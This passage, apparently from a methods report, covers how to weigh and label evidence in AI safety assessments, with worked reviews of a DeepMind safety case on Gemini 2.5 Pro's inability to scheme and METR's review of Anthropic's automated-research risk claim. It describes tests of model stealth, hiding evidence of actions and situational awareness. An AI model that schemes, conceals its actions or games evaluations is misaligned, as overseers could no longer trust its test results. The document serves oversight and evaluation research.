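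The weakness of this method is that the 6-point correction is somebody's opinion. A developer's staff might put it at 1 point and a critic at 15. But a quality score is also an opinion, and a less transparent one, because a reader who sees a weight of 0.25 cannot tell which fault the rater had in mind or whether it raised or lowered the result. The developer can dispute a stated correction of 6 points, ideally by repeating the study with better elicitation.

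When reviewers can't estimate the size of a bias, they can at least state its direction and treat the result as a lower or upper limit.

### Leaving out one kind of input at a time

A writer can also test a conclusion without agreeing on any weights, by removing each kind of input in turn and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The next table shows this test for the claim that Company A's model gives novices little help with a weapon. It starts from even odds, assumes the inputs are independent, and uses invented likelihood ratios of 4.8 for the company's tests, 3 for an outside test, 2 for an expert panel's judgement and 1.2 for a staff survey.

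| Input left out | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 97% |
| Staff survey | 28.8 | 97% |
| Expert judgement | 17.3 | 95% |
| Outside test | 11.5 | 92% |
| Company A's tests | 7.2 | 88% |
| Company A's tests and expert judgement | 3.6 | 78% |

The staff survey hardly matters, so the writer needn't spend long arguing about its quality. But if the decision requires 90% confidence, the conclusion depends on Company A's tests.

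The last row is the right one to use if the experts formed their view by reading the company's results. In that case, anyone who excludes the company's evidence must also exclude the experts' judgement, and the original 97% was too high because it counted some of that evidence twice. A writer should therefore group inputs by where their information came from, regardless of heading. METR's evidence table for its pilot assessment would be a good starting point.

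The writer can do the same check in words by asking whether the conclusion would still hold without everything that only the developer could verify, and printing the answer. But this method can't find a fault that all the inputs share. If every test used a harness that discarded the model's reasoning, removing the tests one at a time would change very little.

### What a missing result suggests

Companies choose which results to publish, as some did with their private entries on Chatbot Arena, so a missing result can also be evidence. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how sure readers are that the test took place.

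If a developer publishes every "safe" result and hides every "unsafe" one, its silence is evidence that the model is unsafe. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely it is that the developer ran the test. Suppose the test has the same error rates as before and readers are 90% sure that the developer ran it. The chance of silence is then 19% if the model is safe (10% from no test being run and 9% from a false alarm) and 91% if it is unsafe. The likelihood ratio is 4.8 in favour of the model being unsafe, which is as strong as the evidence for safety from a "safe" report by a company with *r* = 0.9. If readers are only 10% sure that the developer ran the test, the ratio falls to 1.1, and silence is almost no evidence either way.

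The inference is also weaker when a developer has good reasons for secrecy. If the developer keeps half of its "safe" results confidential for security reasons, the 4.8 falls to 1.6. Companies therefore have some excuse for silence about weapons tests, but much less for silence about tests whose results would not help anyone do harm.

Economists have an argument for why companies should break such silences themselves. If readers assume that a hidden result is average, every company with a better result gains by publishing it. Readers then think less of the companies that remain silent, so the best of those publishes too, and so on until only the worst results stay hidden, a process economists call unravelling. Unravelling happens only if readers know that a result exists and notice that it is missing. Few readers of a system card would notice.

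A report writer can make such gaps easier to see by listing the tests in the developer's previous system card and marking any that are absent from the new one. The developer may have had a reasonable explanation for dropping a test, such as models beginning to get perfect scores, but it should give that explanation publicly.

Selection can mislead even when nobody intends it. Bloomfield and Rushby retell how the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to put armour on its planes during the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Abraham Wald recommended armouring the areas with fewer holes, such as the engines, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back. Similarly, if companies publish system cards only for models that they decide to release, a collection of those cards would be a poor guide to how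 often testing reveals serious danger.

### Weighing evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers break the main claim into smaller claims until each rests on a piece of evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) set out a stricter method that also requires writers to search for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a step in the argument if they held. This search is meant to counter people's tendency to notice only evidence that supports their view.

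In their 2022 report on assessing confidence under this method, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how probable a claim is, given the evidence, from how much the evidence contributed to that probability. A claim may be very probable because everyone already believed it, and it would then look well supported even after a useless test.

Researchers have proposed many confirmation measures to quantify how much evidence contributes. The table compares three of them for one "safe" report with a likelihood ratio of 4.8. It uses natural logarithms, and "not *C*" means the claim is false.

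| Measure | Definition | Reader who started at 50% | Reader who started at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | log [P(*C* given *E*) / P(*C*)] | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Eells | P(*C* given *E*) − P(*C*) | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Good | log [P(*E* given *C*) / P(*E* given not *C*)] | 1.57 | 1.57 |

Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It is the most useful of the three for a public report because it doesn't depend on what the reader believed beforehand. A sceptic and an optimist can apply the same figure to their own starting odds.

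*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses an example from software testing to show the difference between confidence in a conclusion and the strength of the evidence for it. Under the example's assumed figures, a program is about 98.5% likely to be correct before any tests and 99.5% likely after passing them. The tests add only modest evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 3, because a faulty program would also pass 33% of the time. The main cause is the test oracle, the reference that decides whether each answer is right. With a better check on the specification behind the oracle, a faulty program would pass only 13% of the time, and the ratio would rise to about 7.5. AI evaluators have the same problem with answer keys and automated graders.

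Bloomfield and Rushby warn against treating any of these measures as a pass mark. They advise assessors to apply the ideas in words and to use numbers mainly to experiment with different assumptions. Much of the benefit comes from having to consider how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, which people who hope the claim is true may never do.

They also recommend weighing evidence against "something useful", such as the claim that Company A's model can't help a novice make a weapon, rather than "something measured", such as the model's failure on 30 questions.

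### Why a single confidence figure is hard to defend

Safety engineers have no agreed way to measure confidence in a whole case. The methods in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) range from gut feeling on a scale of 0 to 10, through ratios based on counting doubts, to Bayesian networks, which map how probabilities depend on one another. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Graydon and Holloway tested 12 numerical methods by altering the inventors' own examples, and got implausible results from all 12.

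*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) applies numerical confidence to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim is that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The paper assigns illustrative probabilities, based on the available evidence, to the three steps this requires: detecting the attack within one day (60%), revising the safety case within five (90%) and shutting the model down within one (80%). It also assigns probabilities to the assumptions behind these steps.

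They then combined the figures in two ways. Multiplying the probabilities, which is correct if they are independent, gave an overall confidence of about 20%. Adding up the doubts, which gives the lowest confidence the figures allow, gave zero. They also calculated that each of the seven components would need about 99.3% confidence for the whole fragment to reach 95%. A complete safety case has many more components, and 95% may be far too low for a catastrophic risk.

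Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both formulas, but in their 2025 report they no longer recommend either for general use. They explain that the right formula depends on why an argument has several supporting claims. The table shows the results for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and the doubts may add up | 55% |
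| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but they overlap completely | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and the doubts are independent | 99.7% |

A developer that wanted a high figure could get from 55% to 99.7% without new evidence by persuading readers that its three claims were separate lines of support rather than three necessary steps. In the cyberattack example, every step is necessary and follows from the last. Bloomfield and Rushby concluded that multiplying was exactly right there, so the answer was about 20%, not zero.

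Bloomfield and Rushby's method can understate confidence when it is doubtful that two inputs are independent. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by a 90% confidence that the methods are different enough, and get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although a second favourable result should not lower confidence here. If the other 10% is instead treated as the chance that the methods overlap completely, in which case the 95% from testing still stands, the combined confidence is about 99%.

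The probabilities that go into these formulas are just as hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues tried to make them repeatable by replacing a panel of human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst, and saw a summary of the previous round's answers before giving a new estimate. Anyone can rerun such a panel, unlike a meeting of experts. But 50 copies of one model, like the AgentStripes judges, may agree because they make the same mistakes.

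Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to establish numerical confidence in a safety case, but thought that trying could still improve the case by revealing its weakest parts. Bloomfield and Rushby value numbers for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence would help. They also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had worried about its seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. For an AI safety report, it is sensible to keep these calculations in the working papers and state the main assumptions and the weakest steps in the published text.

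### The outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument relied on tests of the model's stealth and its situational awareness, meaning its ability to know about its own circumstances and use that knowledge. An outside team including Barrett and Bloomfield reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

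Two members of the team weighed the test results by asking, for each claim, whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number, but they decided not to publish ratios because the figures would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and more precise arithmetic would not have settled the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use.

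They used five categories instead: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. The results were as follows.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are a good stand-in for the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability at the level that matters | Weak | Weak |

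The claims were worded slightly differently for the two abilities, but for both, the evidence gave moderate support to narrow claims about how the model behaved in these tests and weak support to broad claims about what it could do once deployed. A single grade for "the evidence on stealth" would have hidden the difference in support.

The reviewers also gave some tests more weight than others. They thought a task in which the model had to hide evidence of its actions was especially informative, because success required several steps of concealment. They considered a long strategy task less informative, since a model could fail it through poor planning and still be good at hiding things. They applied similar reasoning to tests of situational awareness, which a model might fail because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly.

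Nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks required the model to realise that it could not finish without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers did not count the tasks as eleven independent pieces of evidence. If each failure had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, eleven independent failures would have a combined ratio of about 86. If the nine similar tasks counted as one piece of evidence and the other two were independent, the combined ratio would be about 3.4.

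The five categories describe how strongly the evidence supports a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true, so "weak confirmation" doesn't mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro probably had a dangerous degree of stealth. The reviewers gave no numerical ranges for the categories, so another team could set the boundary between "weak" and "moderate" differently. They also did not report whether the two assessors had agreed before discussing their ratings. Bloomfield had helped invent the method the team used. The two assessors found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

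## Wording the confidence label, and what readers take from it

Readers of a report need to know how probable each conclusion is (its likelihood) and how good the evidence for it is (the writer's confidence). A forecaster with satellite data and a farmer looking at the sky might both put the chance of rain at 30%, but new information is much more likely to change the farmer's estimate.

### Two scales for likelihood

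American intelligence analysts follow Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which gives two sets of likelihood terms and a percentage range for each term. Mastrandrea and colleagues set out a different scale for the IPCC.

| US intelligence terms | Range | IPCC term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
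| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The same word can mean different things on the two scales. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A safety report that uses such words should therefore print its own scale.

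Neither scale is fine enough for unlikely catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest term covers both one chance in 100 and one in a million, and the American scale stops at 1%. For probabilities this low, a writer should give a number or an order of magnitude, or say that the evidence can't support either.

### What confidence adds to a release decision

ODNI does not let analysts put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. NIU (2024), a critique of confidence levels that the National Intelligence University wrote in 2019, reports that senior readers had found such sentences confusing. An analyst who thought "unlikely, with low confidence" would therefore write something like this:

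> It is unlikely that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. We have low confidence in this judgement, because every test used the version with safeguards.

An IPCC author with low confidence would normally leave out "unlikely" and describe the evidence instead. The American approach suits AI safety reports better, because a developer may have to make a release decision when the evidence is poor and needs the writer's best estimate. However, a developer can quote the first sentence without the second.

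Suppose "unlikely" here means a 25% chance that the model has this ability, and Company A adds safeguards whenever the chance is 10% or more. If the writer has high confidence, six more weeks of testing would probably leave the estimate near 25%, so the company should add the safeguards and has little reason to keep testing.

If the writer has low confidence, the same six weeks might lower the estimate to 5% or raise it to 65%. For the two results to average 25%, the lower one must be twice as likely, so Company A would have a two-in-three chance of learning that it doesn't need the extra safeguards and a one-in-three chance of learning that the model may be too dangerous to release. It should delay the launch, or at least add the safeguards and keep testing. If the company could never run another test, its decision would be the same at either level of confidence, because the estimate would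 still be 25%.

Likelihood and confidence are separate but not fully independent. NIU imagines an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, but claims low confidence in that judgement. NIU calls this nonsensical, because near-certainty requires good evidence. Likewise, a developer with weak evidence shouldn't claim that there is almost no chance of a dangerous capability, unless it has some other strong reason to think so, such as the model being far smaller than any that has shown the capability.

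### How readers interpret likelihood words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at an American university to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the IPCC's authors had in mind. One group saw only the probability words, and another could also open the IPCC's conversion table at any time. Two more groups saw a percentage range beside each probability word, either the IPCC's full range or a narrower one.

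Printing a range beside the word reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%. The table compares the median estimates of the two groups that saw no printed ranges with those of the two groups that did.

| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median without a printed range | Median with a printed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
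| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a printed range, the typical reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Double negatives in a few sentences may have caused some of this confusion, such as one about how unlikely it was that heat waves would not become more frequent. The conversion table helped only a little. Budescu and colleagues also asked for the lowest and highest probabilities each term could mean, and the share of answers that fell entirely within the IPCC's range rose from 6% to 14% for these four terms.

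*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university, reports that the vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%. Printing the probability range doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

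Even so, Verma, Howgego and Padma report that only about 40% of readers who saw the ranges gave answers that matched them. Budescu told the three that some people may have let their beliefs about the climate affect their answers. Readers with strong opinions about AI would probably do the same.

If readers of AI reports make the same mistake, they will overestimate the probability of dangers labelled "very unlikely" and underestimate the probability of those labelled "very likely". The second error is more worrying in a safety report. Budescu suggests changing the definitions to fit ordinary usage. When researchers derived new ranges from American readers' answers and checked them against British and Australian readers' answers, about 40% of the answers matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. AI evaluators have no established scale to protect, so they could adopt ranges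 like these from the start.

### How readers respond to labels on evidence

*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) tested labels for the quality of evidence. In two randomised online trials, 2,140 Americans saw a graphic showing that eye protection reduced the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16% to 5.5%. Some versions described the evidence as "high" quality and others as "low". In the second trial, some people saw no label.

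| Average rating in the second trial, from 1 to 7 | "Low" | No label | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Effectiveness of eye protection | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Likelihood of wearing it | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

People who saw "low" trusted the information less, and thought eye protection less effective, than people who saw no label. The ratings for "high" and no label did not differ significantly, so Schneider and colleagues concluded that people treat unlabelled evidence as if it were of high quality. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the trust rating without a label was about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high", and the trial could not exclude a real difference of up to 0.4 points between "high" and no label.

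The labels had less effect on what people planned to do. In the first trial, people who saw "low" were less willing to wear eye protection than those who saw "high", but there was no significant difference in the second. The first trial also compared "quality of evidence" with "certainty of evidence" and found no difference in trust.

Schneider and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a number, which a confidence interval can express, from uncertainty about the evidence behind it. They cite earlier experiments in which stating a confidence interval often had very little effect on readers' trust in the number or its source. Calling the evidence "low" quality reduced trust more, as it should if the evidence is poor.

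Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, found much weaker effects when they used sentences instead of a label. They randomly gave German adults one of eight summaries of the evidence for an invented tinnitus drug, and analysed 1,633 responses. One summary said the drug's effects were uncertain because the company had not published all its studies. Another said only that the drug needed further research. In both groups, 63% of readers thought the drug definitely or possibly helped. The figure was 67% among those whose summary said studies "show" a benefit and gave no warning.

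Three warnings had some effect. When the summary mentioned small studies, unpublished studies and participants who might differ from other patients, 53% of readers thought the drug definitely or possibly helped, compared with 65% of those who read only the first two warnings. Büchter and colleagues interpret this cautiously, because the effect of three warnings did not differ significantly from that of one.

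This is discouraging for AI reports, because a source descriptor is much the same kind of warning, for example that Company A makes the model and no outsider has seen its transcripts. But the German summaries put their warnings after the claim, in neutral language, and did not explain what the warnings implied. Büchter and colleagues cite research suggesting that a warning has more effect if it comes first. They also mention a trial of information about new drugs in which explaining what the uncertainties meant changed people's intention to take the drug by 12 and 19 percentage points.

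These experiments tested members of the public on health and climate topics. Officials and AI specialists may pay more attention to labels. In Schneider and colleagues' first trial, people who were better with numbers responded more strongly to the difference between "low" and "high". But *Risk communication in tables versus text* cites a study in which policy makers and practitioners misunderstood common icons for the quality of evidence about as widely as the public did.

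### Choosing a form for the label

Labeling every input helps specialists check the writer's reasoning, but most readers can't combine dozens of labels into an overall judgment. Each main conclusion therefore needs its own label. If nobody has assessed the evidence for a conclusion, the report should print "not assessed", since readers may otherwise assume that the evidence is good. Labels on individual inputs matter most when removing the input would change the conclusion, and the rest can go in an appendix.

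The experiments support expressing likelihood as a word with a percentage range beside it. The range can be narrower than the default if the evidence allows. Budescu and colleagues found that 39% of answers fell entirely within the IPCC's range when readers saw narrow ranges, compared with 22% when they saw the full ranges.

A range can also hide a disagreement. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* (Shaping Tomorrow's World) points out that "between 10% and 90%" could mean that every expert is very unsure, or that some experts say 10% and others 90%. Specialists often disagree sharply about AI, so a report on it should specify which meaning is intended.

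A precise probability is of little use if the event it describes is vague. Two readers could agree that "unlikely" means 25% and still disagree about what counts as "meaningful help" to a novice. The report should define the event, for example as a novice completing a named laboratory procedure within a month. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving. A developer who reports that safeguards blocked 98% of attacks should add that 2% succeeded.

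For confidence, words are usually enough, because few writers could defend a number. A grade alone is quick to read but doesn't tell anyone what is wrong with the evidence, while reasons alone may have little effect, as in the German trial. It is sensible to put the grade first, followed by the estimate, the main reason for the grade and what it means for the decision:

> Weak evidence suggests it is unlikely (20–45%) that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. This estimate relies on 30 written questions and one small study, both with the safeguards on. Tests without safeguards could change it substantially, so they should come before any wider release.

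There is some support for writing separate versions for different readers. Büchter and colleagues think GRADE's four levels suit professionals but may be too fine-grained for the public. They suggest giving the public an estimate only when the evidence is rated at least moderate, and otherwise calling the effect "unclear". In a safety report, however, "unclear" could hide a serious warning, so even the shortest version should state which way the weak evidence points.

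Separate versions of a report can also become inconsistent. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes an attribution in its list of key developments but omits it from its executive summary. A short version can safely omit the grades for individual inputs, but each conclusion should keep the same label in every version. Evaluation Cards has a summary view and a detailed view, and a label could have both too.

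### False precision, lobbying and unread evidence

NIU reports a complaint that confidence levels belong in statistics and make analysts' judgements look more precise than they are. Its history of the practice gives the complaint some support. The 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which was badly wrong, stated confidence levels without explaining them. After the first version of Directive 203 required confidence levels in 2007, most agencies settled on "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagreed about the criteria. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default, much as army officers chose B2.

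Defenders of labels can reply that these agencies never agreed on what their levels meant. An AI evaluator could publish its criteria, use only a few levels and omit the level when the evidence can't support one. But clearer rules may not be enough, since NIU found that years of revised guidance had not ended the confusion. Agencies also tested other formats. In January 1976, according to CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency began testing percentages in two of its main product lines. NIU adds that the experiment also used letters for analysts' confidence in their sources, and that the agency later discontinued it.

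NIU recommends testing new guidance before adopting it, and accepting that it may fail the test. An AI evaluator could run such a test with little effort by giving several writers the same evidence to label, then asking readers what they understood. If the writers chose different levels, or readers could not tell "moderate" from "low", the evaluator should give the reasons without a level.

Grades may also invite lobbying. A developer that can launch with "moderate" evidence but not with "low" has a reason to argue for the higher grade, and an evaluator that depends on the developer for access has a reason to give way. However, a developer can lobby just as hard over adjectives in a report with no grades, and outsiders would find it harder to notice that "limited" had become "some". With grades, the evaluator can record its first rating before the developer sees the draft, then publish any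 later change with the reason for it. Such a change may well be justified, for example if the developer points out a test that the evaluator overlooked. A second rater who has no dealings with the developer would make it harder for the developer and evaluator to settle the grade in private.

Some readers will use a confidence label to skip the evidence, but many officials and journalists would not have read the full evidence anyway, and a good label at least gives them its main weakness. The greater danger is that someone copies the conclusion without the label. Writers can reduce this risk by putting the most important limitation in the conclusion itself. For example, "The model is unlikely to help novices make a weapon while its safeguards are on" is harder to misquote than the same claim with the condition in a footnote.

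## One risk claim worked through: Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development as "very low". METR reviewed that rating in May and published its labels and most of its reasons, so outsiders can trace how a few inputs of uneven credibility led to a conclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes three dangers: sudden shifts of power within or between countries, AI systems with dangerous goals doing most of the research, and extreme acceleration of AI itself. The argument that the risk was very low had three steps:

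1. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. The model was therefore far from automating all of Anthropic's AI research.
3. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so the company used it as an early proxy for other fields, such as energy and cyberwarfare.

The first step left some margin for error, because a model could match a junior researcher and still be unable to run a whole laboratory.

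### Anthropic's tests and staff survey

| Input | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| Internal coding suite: improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Internal research suite: scaled-down versions of research projects | 0.613, above the 0.6 limit for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher |
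| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody believed that the model met the threshold |
| Monitoring of the pace of progress | Roughly steady for about a year, with low confidence |

The tests gave the claim little support. The coding suite was saturated, meaning the model scored too close to the maximum to show the limits of its ability. On the research suite, the model passed the threshold the designer had set for ruling the ability out. lifearchitect (2026), in *The Memo*, quotes Anthropic's admission that its saturated tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out a high level of autonomy.

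METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic relied mainly on its staff survey. Anthropic asked staff whether better tools and scaffolding could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results would have been the same whether all 16 respondents put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

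Five of the 16 people first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

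Follow-ups can clear up real misunderstandings, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. The conversations could therefore reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it. Nobody checked whether any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on staff, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

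The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic named the survey after ASL-4, a stricter tier of its safety policy, and told staff that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached that tier. The table with the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

The monitoring was a different kind of evidence. Anthropic estimated how much more computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one, then looked for signs that progress was speeding up. It described this work as early-stage. METR saw some unpublished results, an analysis of how staff used the model, and examples of the model's mistakes. It thought the additional material was meaningful evidence of lower risk, but not enough to show that the risk was very low.

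### METR's three columns

METR gave each of Anthropic's main claims three labels. "Analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic was realistic about its strength. "Adequacy of information" covers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. The third label records whether METR agrees with the claim, based on evidence from any source.

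The first two columns use these labels:

- **Sufficient:** METR found no issues, or only minor ones that are unlikely to affect the key conclusion.
- **Significant issue(s):** at least one issue creates meaningful uncertainty about the claim or part of it, but does not affect the key conclusion.
- **Critical issue(s):** at least one issue is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion. METR did not use this label here.

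| Anthropic's claim, shortened | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issue(s) | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
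| It would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| Anthropic must report more fully if it becomes less sure of the model's limits | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR had four significant issues with the reasoning. The survey's lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50%, and METR doubted, based on its own randomised trial of software developers, that respondents could accurately judge AI's effect on their work. METR also wanted an argument for why AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. Finally, it objected that AI could greatly accelerate progress without full automation, for instance by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

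METR rated the follow-ups, the wording and the small sample as minor issues. The follow-ups and the wording would both have pushed answers towards a lower risk, so together they may be more than a minor issue.

The table comes from an updated review, in which METR assumed that Anthropic would correct its summary of the survey. METR's original review treated the miscounted answer as a significant issue with the adequacy of information, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use that version. The "sufficient" labels for information therefore apply to the corrected summary METR expected rather than to what Anthropic published in February.

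The heading "adequacy of information" is also easy to misread. The column measures how clearly Anthropic presented its evidence, not how strong the evidence was, so "clarity of evidence" would have been a better heading. METR could therefore, without contradiction, call the information "sufficient" for the claim that the risk is very low and write in its summary that the evidence was "inadequate to establish" that claim.

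More seriously, the label for reasoning depends partly on whether METR already believes the conclusion. METR wrote that, without outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and called some issues critical if the answers were not good enough. The same flaw in the survey could therefore be labeled "significant" or "critical", depending on evidence unrelated to the survey. Army officers had similar trouble keeping the two halves of an Admiralty rating separate. A reviewer could avoid this by rating the argument on the developer's evidence alone before considering anything else.

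### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

METR would probably have disagreed with "very low" if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own measurements, including estimates of the length of software tasks Opus 4.6 could complete, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

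To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that Anthropic's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2 and that independent outside evidence has a ratio of 20. A reviewer who starts from even odds would give the claim a 67% chance of being true on Anthropic's evidence alone, 95% on the outside evidence alone, and 98% on both. That reviewer could accept the claim and still criticise Anthropic for publishing only enough evidence to reach 67%.

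The months of public use are good evidence against full automation, because many people had tried the model with their own tools and would probably have noticed if it could take over a whole field of research. Public use is weaker evidence against a large acceleration inside an AI company, which outsiders might not notice. This may be why METR agreed that the risk was very low but remained uncertain whether a lack of full automation was enough to make it low.

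This evidence is also limited by its timing, because Anthropic could not have used months of public experience with the model to decide whether to release it. METR's separate review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 has the same limitation. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but would have been less confident without weeks of public use free of major incidents.

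### Limits on METR's review

Anthropic could have vetoed the review. A non-disclosure agreement also let the company check the text before publication, mainly to redact sensitive information. It made no redactions, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. Readers could therefore have noticed if Anthropic had vetoed the review, which gives them some protection. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, and it obtained such terms for its pilot assessment of four companies.

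METR reviewed one of the four risk areas in Anthropic's report. It did not examine the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it lacked the expertise to investigate closely whether AI research is a good proxy for those fields. It also did not check whether Anthropic had good reasons to keep so much of its evidence private.

The review also depended on Anthropic's honesty. After its 2025 pilot review of another Anthropic report, METR acknowledged that it had assumed good faith for many claims and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. In 2026, it still had only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations with the five employees.

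METR's labels don't show that it produced some of the evidence that settled its view. It had not collected those measurements for this review, which reduces the risk that it chose them to fit its view. Even so, a second reviewer who had no part in the measurements could usefully have rated METR's evidence by the standards METR applied to Anthropic's.

### The same inputs under three other schemes

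Neither the company nor the reviewer used the Admiralty code, GRADE or R-BED. This report applies those schemes to the published evidence, and another rater could reasonably choose different ratings from the ones below.

The Admiralty code gives a letter for the source and a number for how well the information fits with what else is known.

| Input and what it implies | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
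| Staff survey: the model can't replace a researcher | C2 | Staff know the work but may judge AI poorly; other evidence agrees with them |
| Internal tests: the model scores near or above the limits | B3 | The scores fit the model's known ability, but no outsider has repeated them |
| Monitoring: progress is steady | B3 | Plausible, but Anthropic itself has low confidence in it |
| METR's measurements: the model is still limited | B2 | A good record, and other evidence agrees |
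| Public use: nobody has reported automation | None | There is no report to rate |

The survey is rated only one letter below METR's measurements, although METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk. It gets a 2 because other evidence supports its conclusion, not because Anthropic conducted it well. The code also cannot show that the internal test scores may be true but do not support Anthropic's case.

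The next table applies GRADE and R-BED, first to Anthropic's evidence alone and then to everything METR considered.

| Claim | Evidence considered | GRADE-style certainty | R-BED status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research | Anthropic's alone | Very low | Unresolved |
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research | All | Moderate | Supported (bounded) |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Anthropic's alone | Very low | Unresolved |
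| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | All | Low | Unresolved |

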